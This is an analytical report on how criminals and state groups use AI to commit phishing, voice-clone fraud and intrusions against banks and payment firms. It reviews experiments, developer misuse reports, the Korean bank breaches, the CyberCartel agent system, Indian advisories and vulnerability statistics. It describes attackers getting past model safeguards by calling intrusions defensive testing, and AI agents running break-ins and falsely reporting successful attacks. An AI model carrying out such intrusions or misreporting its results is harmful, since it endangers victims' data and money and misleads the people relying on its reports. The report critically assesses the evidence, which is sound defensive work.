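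These voices belonged to strangers, whereas a clone used to impersonate a colleague or a customer has to pass for one particular person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, although they recognised AI speech as artificial about 60 per cent of the time. For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) collected 780 judgements from 195 people, nearly nine in ten of them aged 21 to 30.

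None of these three experiments asked anyone to approve a payment, and detection is a poor measure of whether people would. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people complied with scam calls despite being suspicious. They also cite ViKing, an automated calling system that obtained sensitive information from participants in controlled experiments. This is closer to fraud than a listening test is, but a scammer would still have to turn the information into money.

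### From a click to stolen money

| Experiment | Last step measured | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | A click | Stolen passwords, payments, bank checks |
| Czybik and colleagues | A click | Mail filters during delivery, and everything after the click |
| Heiding and Lermen | A click | A comparison group, payments, bank checks |
| Francia and colleagues | A stated intention | Real inboxes, mail filters, actual behaviour |
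| Gressel and colleagues | Installing a harmless app | Payments, bank warnings and delays, laundering |
| Bhatti and colleagues | A guess about the voice | Conversation, any request, staff procedures for checking callers |

Mail filters may give little protection against these emails. The university exempted the sender from filtering during Czybik and colleagues' main experiment, but when the researchers tested its commercial filter on 3,949 of the emails, it flagged only one. AI may make better filters. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to establish that such a filter is usable. The result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent, and a bank could not use a filter that blocked one genuine email in seven.

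Banks can still stop a scam when the victim tries to pay. One of the 12 seniors who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. Delaying a payment probably works best against scams that rely on urgency. It may do less for a victim of romance baiting, who has trusted the scammer for months and may insist that the payment is genuine.

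The thief must then move the money before the bank can recall it. None of the experiments covers this step, and it may limit how much criminals gain from scale. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 emails, 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment and the bank stops half the payments. If AI raises the click rate from 4 to 10 per cent, the payments the gang receives rise in proportion, from about five to about 12. But if the gang's accounts can take only eight payments before banks close them, the total rises only from five to eight. Banks that close such accounts quickly can therefore reduce the uplift without having to detect AI-written messages.

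## Misuse reported by AI developers and security firms

Most of what the public knows about how real attackers use AI comes from AI developers, who look for misuse among their own customers, and from security firms, which investigate break-ins and the computers attackers use.

### What developers and security firms can see

A developer can see who registered an account, what the user asked and what the model answered. When the model works as an agent, the developer can also see which tools it ran. The developer can therefore catch an operation while it is still being prepared. Outside reporting sometimes helps to identify the user. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) linked some accounts to groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the same email address to register with ChatGPT and to send phishing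 messages.

The developer usually can no longer observe the operation once the user takes the output elsewhere. It cannot see requests to other companies' models, and it receives no data from a model running on the attacker's own computer. It can also misidentify the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several attackers who used access keys stolen from paying customers, so their activity appeared under those customers' names and on their bills.

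Security firms can use files and login records on a victim's system to establish that a break-in happened and what the intruder took, but this evidence rarely shows whether a person or a model wrote the code. If the attackers leave their own servers open to the internet, investigators may also find notes, scripts and logs of sessions with a model, though this method mostly catches careless attackers.

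### An extortionist with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the programming agent Claude Code to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Some of the stolen data came from a financial institution. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

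The case matters because the AI helped at almost every stage, and small gains at many stages multiply. Anthropic puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one place but says elsewhere that they sometimes exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid. The ransom notes it published are simulations, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the originals.

The same report describes people who seemed unable to do their work without AI. A seller in Britain offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not write its main components unaided. North Korean workers held programming jobs at Western companies under false identities while asking Claude about very basic tasks. If Anthropic is right, AI enabled these people to do work they could not otherwise do, rather than only helping them work faster. However, Anthropic inferred their lack of skill largely from what they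 asked, and people also ask for help with things they could do more slowly themselves.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It mentioned technology companies and government agencies among the victims, but no financial institution.

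Human operators chose the targets, and the group's software divided the work among several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators had misrepresented this work as defensive testing. They reviewed the results at set points and decided whether to continue. In one illustration, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

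Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The figure excludes building the software that directed the agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had built that software and called it the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI.

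The share of work done by AI is also different from uplift. Suppose a campaign would take 1,000 hours by hand, 300 with ordinary automated tools and 150 with AI. AI would cut the manual work by 85 per cent, but it would only halve the labour competent attackers would otherwise need. Anthropic's figure could reflect a gain of this size or a much larger one, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools that already automate parts of an attack.

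The model also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacking computers. Without them, other organisations could not check whether the group had attacked them too, or verify Anthropic's account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, contrasts this with the detailed indicators that American and allied government agencies included in a recent warning about Chinese espionage.

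The researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all standard ones that security products could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Others questioned the company's motives, including Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt", as heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported.

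Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. He agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. To support the attribution to China, he cited overlaps with known groups, the choice of targets and a nine-to-six working day with weekends off, but said he could not disclose all the evidence. Sharing the indicators privately helped the organisations that received them but did not let anyone else verify the account.

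Anthropic has since moved towards its critics on both points. In its September 2026 report, it published indicators for several cases and conceded that the attacks mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing. It now argues that AI has changed the cost of attacks more than the techniques. This argument is stronger than its earlier emphasis on autonomy, because an attack that a bank can stop can still succeed against another firm if the attacker can afford many more attempts.

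### The record in 2026

The cases in Anthropic's September report involve a wider range of attackers than the company described in 2025.

| Actor | Targets | Role of the AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mostly linked to government and defence | Built tools, ran phishing, altered malware that security products had detected | Took mail records from at least eight organisations |
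| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Carried out much of the intrusion and data theft | Took data on about 200 customers of one provider, and millions of payment card records from another company |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | About 50 organisations, some in finance | Searched for new flaws and assisted intrusions | Stole student data and found new flaws in a security product |
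| One French-speaking activist | 42 political, media and related organisations | Wrote tools and managed other agents | Got into at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Tested websites and exploited weaknesses | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

In most of the operations, the AI acted on systems or coordinated other agents instead of only giving advice. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. In several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step, so the damage did not depend on how autonomously the AI acted.

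All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on the stronger Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on those models may have deterred or stopped attackers. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or used the stronger ones without being detected. Whatever the reason, the cases provide little evidence of what a criminal could do with the best models of late 2026.

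The largest fraud case resembles the week-long trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues, on a far greater scale. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person. The studio also used paid workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and reassure suspicious users. It charged users for further messages. The case shows that AI can keep up deceptive conversations with thousands of people at once, but not how profitable this is, because Anthropic gives no total for what users paid.

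OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a smaller scheme in which a network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. An automated chatbot sent some of the messages, and people using ChatGPT by hand sent others. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), part of the company's October 2025 report, covers cases from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria in which fraudsters used the model for scripts, translation and impersonation. All of these schemes still relied on human workers.

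According to Anthropic, in July 2026 Microsoft described one of the suspected Russian group's methods of theft, which gives that case some outside support. Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy the abilities of AI models without permission, which could give attackers capable models without the original developer's safeguards.

### Hunt.io's exposed servers

In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io, without a developer's help, found a server that attackers had left open. It held 2,431 files, including stolen data, attack notes in Chinese and records of AI use. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), published in July, concludes that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model did the reasoning while Claude Code carried out the steps. The firm judged the activity consistent with Chinese attackers but did not name a group.

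| Target | Confirmed outcome |
|---|---|
| Afghan government | Took source code and passwords for a system that handles citizens' complaints |
| Thai government | Took employees' names and identity numbers |
| Taiwanese companies | Broke into a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms equipment maker |
| US government bodies | Scanned systems and prepared imitation web pages, with no confirmed break-in |
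| Payment and billing firms | Took details of four administrator accounts from a large payment platform, and failed to guess passwords at billing platforms |

The attacks reported in "four countries" therefore had very different results. Hunt.io's summary also lists Taiwan among the places where attackers exploited government systems, but the two Taiwanese break-ins it describes were at private companies. The files show that the operators wanted access to the financial sector and obtained some account details, but they contain no evidence of stolen money.

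The case also shows that developers can't always see how their software is misused. Anthropic's Claude Code can send requests to another company's model. If DeepSeek did the reasoning, Anthropic may have received few or none of the requests the attackers made through Claude Code.

Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a separate operation with the same pattern, which used software that could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The operation's most extensive break-in was at a district government in Beijing, where the operator took staff account records and some patients' health information. An AI agent also wrongly reported that one attack had worked. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the system kept assigning tasks as if the attack had succeeded. Invented results, already a problem in Anthropic's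 2025 case, can waste an attacker's time even when the attacker pays for little labour.

### No denominator and no comparison group

None of these companies publishes the figures needed to calculate how common misuse is. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that count depends on how hard the company looked. If a developer catches 10 per cent of malicious groups one year and 20 per cent the next, its count doubles even if the number of groups stays the same.

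In a rare comparison, the company found in October 2025 that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The ratio does not measure the balance of harm, since one fraudster can send a single AI-written script to thousands of people, while a worried customer usually checks one message.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so readers who treat them as typical will overestimate how capable the average malicious user is. Reports also differ in subject. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers propaganda and contains no hacking or fraud cases, but that doesn't mean such cases had stopped. The most careful attackers may never appear in any report. OpenAI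 notes that one Chinese programme of covert operations favours Chinese open-weight models run locally, which American developers cannot monitor.

Commercial interests can affect which cases companies report and how they describe them. An AI developer benefits from appearing to have a powerful model and a vigilant security team, and Hunt.io ends its July report by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. OpenAI's June report partly concerns accounts that were attacking OpenAI's own reputation. These interests are a reason to distrust dramatic wording more than specific facts, particularly facts that embarrass the company. For example, Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its model helped steal data from real victims. Hunt.io's recovered files make the general pattern of agents carrying out intrusions more credible, though they cannot confirm the details of Anthropic's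 espionage case.

It is hardest to establish what the attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic now defines uplift in its cyber cases as the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gives an attacker, but has no comparison group. Its claim that one person did the work of a team is an expert's estimate. Some of these groups were already stealing data before they adopted AI, so their later thefts cannot all count as uplift.

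Investigators could learn more by comparing the same group's victims and working speed before and after it began to use a model. Bans might also serve as a rough test, since a group that depends on a model should slow down when it loses access. But Klein told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that some actors had moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement became too troublesome. So a group that keeps working after a ban may still depend on AI and have switched to another model.

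## AI-assisted attacks on banks and payment firms in 2026

Financial institutions were among the targets of the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, but Anthropic did not confirm a break-in at any of them. The attacks of autumn 2026 had confirmed victims. Someone used an AI testing tool to take customer data from South Korean banks, a Latin American gang used several companies' models against more than 400 financial targets, and India's government warned that intruders were using AI tools to get money out of lenders and payment firms.

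### South Korea: what the banks lost

The Korean attacks came to light on 30 September. The next day Shinhan Bank reported that they had exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, and a day later KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Park (2026) in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*. By 6 October the count had reached at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026) in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Yegaram Savings Bank had lost the data of some 40,000 customers, according to Coker (2026) in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, so Yegaram and Shinhan together accounted for about 96 per cent of the people affected.

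By 22 October, regulators' totals had risen to 16 financial companies with confirmed hacking incidents and roughly 100,000 people affected, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). The company total may include incidents unrelated to this attacker, so 16 is better read as an upper limit on the size of the known campaign.

The banks reported that customer data had been stolen, but no money. The stolen records included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which fraudsters could use to pose as lenders. On 6 October the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams. The breach was small by Korean standards. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, compares it with a breach a year earlier at the retailer Coupang, which lost data on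 33 million users, about 330 times as many people.

The Korean case seems to be the first in which attackers using an AI agent broke into several banks within days in a single campaign. Smalley describes the incidents more broadly as the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That is doubtful, because Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that an extortionist who used Claude Code stole data from a financial institution.

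### Who did it, and for what

The fullest account of the attacker is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October by the American security firm CrowdStrike. The firm traced the attacks to one internet address and found that the attacker had left folders open to anyone, as the attackers Hunt.io described had done earlier in the year. The folders held the settings of an AI testing tool called ARTEX and records of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code.

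The best available explanation is that a lone Chinese-speaking attacker was behind the breaches, but this is unproven. In one session the user asked for a security researcher's résumé and gave an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong province. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker but could not confirm it. The user had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. The use of a Chinese tool is weak evidence of a Chinese attacker, since anyone can download it. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean police were still considering both an individual and an organised group, and had found that most of the 28 internet addresses they had identified were used to hide the attacker's tracks.

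CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker and wanted money. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, quotes the firm's grounds, which are the Chinese-made tool and the Chinese-language prompts. These support the conclusion about language but not the one about money. The better evidence of a financial motive is that the attacker asked an AI assistant where criminals sell Korean data and wanted help finding groups that trade it. This shows an intention to sell data, but not that anyone bought it. Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University suggested to Lee that the attacks may have been a first test before larger ones, which would be compatible with a financial motive or a different one.

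### The program and the model behind it

Many headlines about the case named Claude, while others named a Chinese AI tool. The headlines confused two kinds of software, agent programs and language models. An agent program, such as ARTEX or Claude Code, sends a description of the task to a language model, which does the reasoning and decides what to do next. The program carries out that decision and sends back the result. The user can often switch to another company's model by changing a setting, and the program will work much as before.

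ARTEX is a free tool for automated penetration testing that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026, with a notice that people should not use it against live systems. It contains no language model. The Korean attacker used ARTEX to find flaws and break in, mainly connecting it to V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Coker reports that the attacker also ran sessions in Claude Code with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and with Elon Musk's Grok 4.6.

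"The hacker used Claude" could mean that an Anthropic model did the work, or only that an Anthropic program passed requests to another developer's model. CrowdStrike listed Claude among the models involved, and both Coker and Claims Journal write that the attacker asked Claude about selling the data. But other models were running inside Claude Code, so it is unclear from these accounts which model answered that question. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters.

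The difference determines which company could have noticed the requests, because refusals and monitoring are mostly handled by the model and the company that runs it. If Grok received a request through Claude Code, Grok's developer, xAI, had a chance to refuse it, and Anthropic may never have seen it. Hunt.io had found the same arrangement in July, with Claude Code connected to DeepSeek's model.

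It also limits what a program's maker can do. ARTEX's developer announced that "bad actors" had abused the tool and that there would be no more public versions. As Park points out, this doesn't affect the copies people already have, and an attacker can keep improving a copy just by connecting it to a newer model.

### How much the AI added in Korea

Moon asked Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, what AI had allowed this relatively unskilled attacker to do. "All of it," Meyers replied. If Meyers is right, the attacker could not have found or used the flaws without AI, which would be the strongest form of uplift.

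It may not have been quite so strong. The attacks Meyers described used a familiar type of website flaw, and free tools for finding it existed long before language models. The proper comparison is with what the same person would have achieved using those older tools, which nobody knows. The résumé, if genuine, also suggests that the person was interested in a security career and was not a complete beginner.

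The argument from speed is more convincing. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told Lee that people would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Reuters counted at least nine banks as victims or reported targets within about ten days. Even if an older scanner could have found each flaw, someone would have had to read its results, discard the false alarms and adapt the next step to each bank. An agent does this for many targets at once, so the gain would be in the number of attempts, one of the factors that Murray and colleagues multiply to estimate harm.

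These attacks would not have worked against well-maintained systems. Meyers told Moon that the systems the attacker entered had "no security and poor hygiene". Most were not the banks' core platforms. At one bank the attacker got in through a service that loan brokers use to check applications, and at another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. Meyers argued that banks leave such systems exposed when they test only their central ones. Lee Eog-won, the chairman of the Financial Services Commission, admitted to parliament that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

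This fits the AI Security Institute's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks. The Korean banks are large and may defend their core systems well, but each also owns many smaller systems, some of which were more like the institute's undefended test range than a bank's core systems. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected attempts and confirmed no leaks, so attacks in the same wave could fail. It is unclear whether better defences or luck explains the difference.

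### Did customers withdraw their money?

Park reports that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the five largest lenders after the breaches, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. This was a drop of 3 per cent, or about 15 billion dollars. If customers withdrew the money because the attacks frightened them, the damage went far beyond the stolen data.

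The customers whose data leaked cannot have caused the 20.1 trillion won fall by themselves. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together reported about 25,200 affected customers, who would have had to withdraw an average of almost 800 million won (roughly 600,000 dollars) each. The breaches could explain the fall only if they also alarmed a great many customers whose data had not leaked.

The 3 per cent fall is also measured from 30 September, the end of a month and a quarter, when current accounts often swell with wages and with cash that companies hold to pay bills. Some of that money normally leaves in the following days. Park gives no figures for early October in earlier years, which would show whether a fall of this size is unusual.

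Comparing individual banks would better show whether the breaches drove customers away. If they did, Shinhan should have lost a larger share of its deposits than Woori or NongHyup, where no leak was confirmed. But the published figures combine all five banks and leave out Yegaram, the savings bank with the most victims.

Fixed-term deposits also fell, by 2.7 trillion won, after rising for five months, so customers were not just moving cash into them to earn more interest. They may have moved it into shares or other investments for reasons unrelated to the breaches. The only evidence that the breaches caused the withdrawals is that the money left after the breaches became public.

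### CyberCartel: 400 targets, an unknown number of victims

On 21 October Straiker, a startup that sells security for AI agents, reported a much more elaborate system in *CARLIY0S*. The system belonged to a group with a Mexican front company, some of whose members belong to CyberCartel, a gang that has attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. The group had moved from manual hacking and simple scripts to a system built around several commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus, xAI's Grok and a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

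Claude models in four roles proposed and debated ways to attack a target, and one of them made the final decision. Another Claude model set the objective from inside Cursor, a programming tool made by a different company. Grok's part is less clear. Straiker writes that five Grok agents helped to collect the stolen records, while Smith (2026) writes in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* that they analysed data the system had already collected.

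The case became known through The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, which gave the number of targets as more than 400. The headline of a later account, Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, states that the gang stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions, which Straiker has not claimed. Straiker has declined to reveal how many of the targets the group broke into or how much money they lost, saying the affected organisations need to be able to respond first. Smith adds that Straiker did not check the outcome for any individual target.

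| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 | Financial targets | How many the group broke into |
| More than 270 | AI-written reports on testing organisations, May to September 2026 | Whether the attacks in them worked |
| 4,493 | Records in the group's store of stolen data | How many people and firms they came from |

The number of institutions breached is therefore unknown, but it is almost certainly above zero, because the stolen data included passwords, access keys, 903 account numbers and 2,911 email addresses. Noriega (2026) reports in *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* that some of the material related to SPEI, Mexico's system for payments between banks, but nobody has published evidence that it was used to make a payment. As in the espionage campaign of 2025, there may have been far fewer break-ins than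 targets.

Straiker obtained its evidence from a copy of the group's working files, which the group had exposed by mistake. Vinay Pidathala, who leads the company's AI security research, told Smith that the files were very unlikely to be a decoy, given the volume and detail of the more than 270 reports in them. His argument is weaker because he also says that AI generated every report, and AI can produce a long, specific report for very little money, even about an attack that failed. Hunt.io had already found an agent that kept building on a break-in that had never happened. Anthropic's response is better evidence that the files are real. According to The Information, it investigated and blocked the group's access to Claude, so it evidently found accounts to block.

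The group's members were stealing from banks before language models existed, so their thefts would not have stopped without AI. When the models refused requests, as they sometimes did, the system used attack code that the group had prepared in advance. Both facts suggest that the group was already capable and gained mainly in scale. If a specialist needs a working week to test one organisation and write up the results, producing 270 reports in five months would take about a dozen specialists. The group avoided most of that labour if the AI reports were as good as theirs, but outsiders cannot judge the reports' quality because Straiker has not published them.

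The group's settings also listed a model from Anthropic's stronger Fable line, but Pidathala told Smith that this does not show the model ever ran. Neither the Korean attacker nor CyberCartel is known to have used a model that its developer restricted to selected partners.

### India: when the money itself moves

The Indian warnings concern theft more directly. An alert dated 20 November 2026 in the *Advisories* of CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, covers two kinds of incident. In some, criminals made unauthorised payments through firms that process payments for government bodies or pay suppliers and partners. They altered the business records or approval arrangements that determine who gets paid, and the firms' own systems then sent the money as normal. In "separate threat-hunting activities", the agency found attackers using AI agents to search for exposed systems and break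 into them.

CERT-In's advisory treats payment fraud and AI intrusions separately, and does not say that AI altered the payment records. News reports combined the two. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) reported that criminals were using AI tools to manipulate payment processes. That may be true of some incidents, but it goes beyond the advisory.

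An earlier advisory makes the connection more directly. It updated a warning of 9 October and named lenders, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the campaign, which the agency called "Crafty Falcon", combined unauthorised transfers with AI tools that could write attack code for a particular target and adapt it to the target's responses, with little human help. The tools were publicly available, as in Korea.

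Old weaknesses also mattered. Successful intrusions continued after the October warning, even at some firms that had tried to fix their systems. In several cases, attackers came back because the firm had not fully repaired a known flaw. They often chose weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching. In the payment fraud, the weakness was procedural. Firms checked whether a payment matched their records, but not whether someone had changed the records. Having a second person confirm every change of payee might close that gap, but more secure software would not.

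The agency has published neither a list of victims nor a total loss. Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* describes the transactions as "multi-crore", which means tens of millions of rupees or more. The Indian cases went further than the Korean ones because the attackers got false payments past the checks, though there is little evidence that AI helped with that stage.

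### The same questions for all three

| | South Korea | CyberCartel | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI did | Found flaws and helped break in; advised on selling data | Planned attacks, wrote reports, handled stolen data | Searched for flaws, wrote and adapted attack code |
| Models | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, reportedly Claude | Claude Sonnet and Opus, Grok, Kimi | Not named |
| Existing weaknesses | Neglected systems for brokers and staff | Flaws listed in the group's own reports | Unrepaired flaws; no independent check on changed records |
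| Known losses | Personal data, up to about 100,000 people | Passwords, account details and other records | Money, total unpublished |
| Main evidence | Bank and regulator statements, attacker's files | One company's copy of the group's files | A government agency's summaries |

The Korean evidence is the strongest because it comes from several sources. The banks disclosed the breaches despite having every reason to keep quiet, Korean investigators reportedly found traces of ARTEX, and CrowdStrike recovered the session records from the attacker's own servers. Almost everything known about CyberCartel comes from Straiker, which sells protection against this kind of threat. CrowdStrike does too, but others have confirmed the breaches it describes. CERT-In sells no product and sees reports from many firms, but it publishes its conclusions without the underlying cases, so outsiders cannot tell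 how often attacks succeeded because of AI.

In all three cases the attackers could have exploited at least some of the same weaknesses without AI, and in India they may have done so. AI therefore appears to matter less to whether attackers can breach a particular neglected system than to how many such systems they breach in a given month. Banks have always had neglected systems that nobody had attacked, partly because few people had the time and skill to look for them.

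The session records from Korea could help measure this, since they should show how often the person intervened, how many banks the agent tried, and how long each attempt took. Researchers could then run the same tool with a weaker model against copies of the affected systems, or give novices an ordinary scanner and the same number of days to attack those copies. The banks would have to supply the copies, and so far none has offered.

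## Statistics on software flaws, breaches and financial losses

The South Korean attacks suggest that AI lets one person attack many banks at once. If many criminals gained as much from AI, overall statistics should eventually show new flaws being exploited sooner, more break-ins and larger losses. Most of these figures have worsened, but several were already worsening before the 2026 models existed. The figure that has changed most, the number of published flaws, mainly reflects the work of defenders.

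### Published flaws

Software makers and security organisations record vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually with a severity score out of ten. Flaws that score nine or more are "critical". Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which assigns severity slightly differently, gives similar figures for the spring and much higher ones since then.

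| Period | Critical flaws | Critical flaws per day | All published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 332 | 11 | 3,983 |
| March 2026 | 621 | 20 | 5,923 |
| April 2026 | 557 | 19 | 5,649 |
| June 2026 | 928 | 31 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 1,814 | 59 | 12,252 |
| November 2026 | 1,439 | 48 | 17,223 |

At mid-year FIRST, an association of security response teams, projected about 66,000 software flaws for the year, 46 per cent above its original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the total passed that number in September.

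AI very probably explains much of the increase. To exclude unreliable reports, Epoch AI (2026) also ran a count limited to 21 major software makers and open-source projects. It found about 2,500 high-severity and critical flaws in July, five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. But it adds that more people may have been looking for bugs. Aldasoro and colleagues point to the growth of the software industry and of the security research community. Changes in record-keeping also affect the totals. When the Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024, it registered thousands of bug fixes.

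The catalogue also leaves out flaws that attackers find and keep secret. A rising count is therefore good evidence that AI helps people who report flaws, but it provides little evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

Firefox is the clearest example because Mozilla has published how it found its bugs. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the browser received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Aldasoro and colleagues call this a sixfold jump, which is right relative to March. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the increase at nearly twentyfold, based on the 2025 monthly average of 21.5.

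Mythos Preview found roughly 73 per cent of April's bugs. Outside reporters and older techniques such as fuzzing found about 78 bugs, more than three times the 2025 average for all sources. Some of the outside reporters may have used AI, but the increase also suggests that people were searching harder. On their own, most of these bugs would not have let an attacker take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence. Mozilla's logs showed the models repeatedly trying an escape route that its engineers had closed with a design change after earlier reports.

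### The repair backlog

Finding software flaws protects users only if the flaws are then fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in their software within a month. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly.

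A much-discussed estimate that less than 1 per cent had been fixed concerns flaws from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, not those found by the partners. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, divided 202 fixes by 26,153 findings to get 0.8 per cent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), those findings included every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models had produced, counted before anyone had checked them.

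By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 such candidates, reported 5,087 of them to software maintainers and learned of 629 fixes. Those fixes amount to 1.7 per cent of the candidates and 12 per cent of the flaws reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives only 217 fixes, because it uses Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes than the company's total. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic benefits if its model looks productive. The 12 per cent figure is the better measure of how maintainers are coping, although many of the reports are recent.

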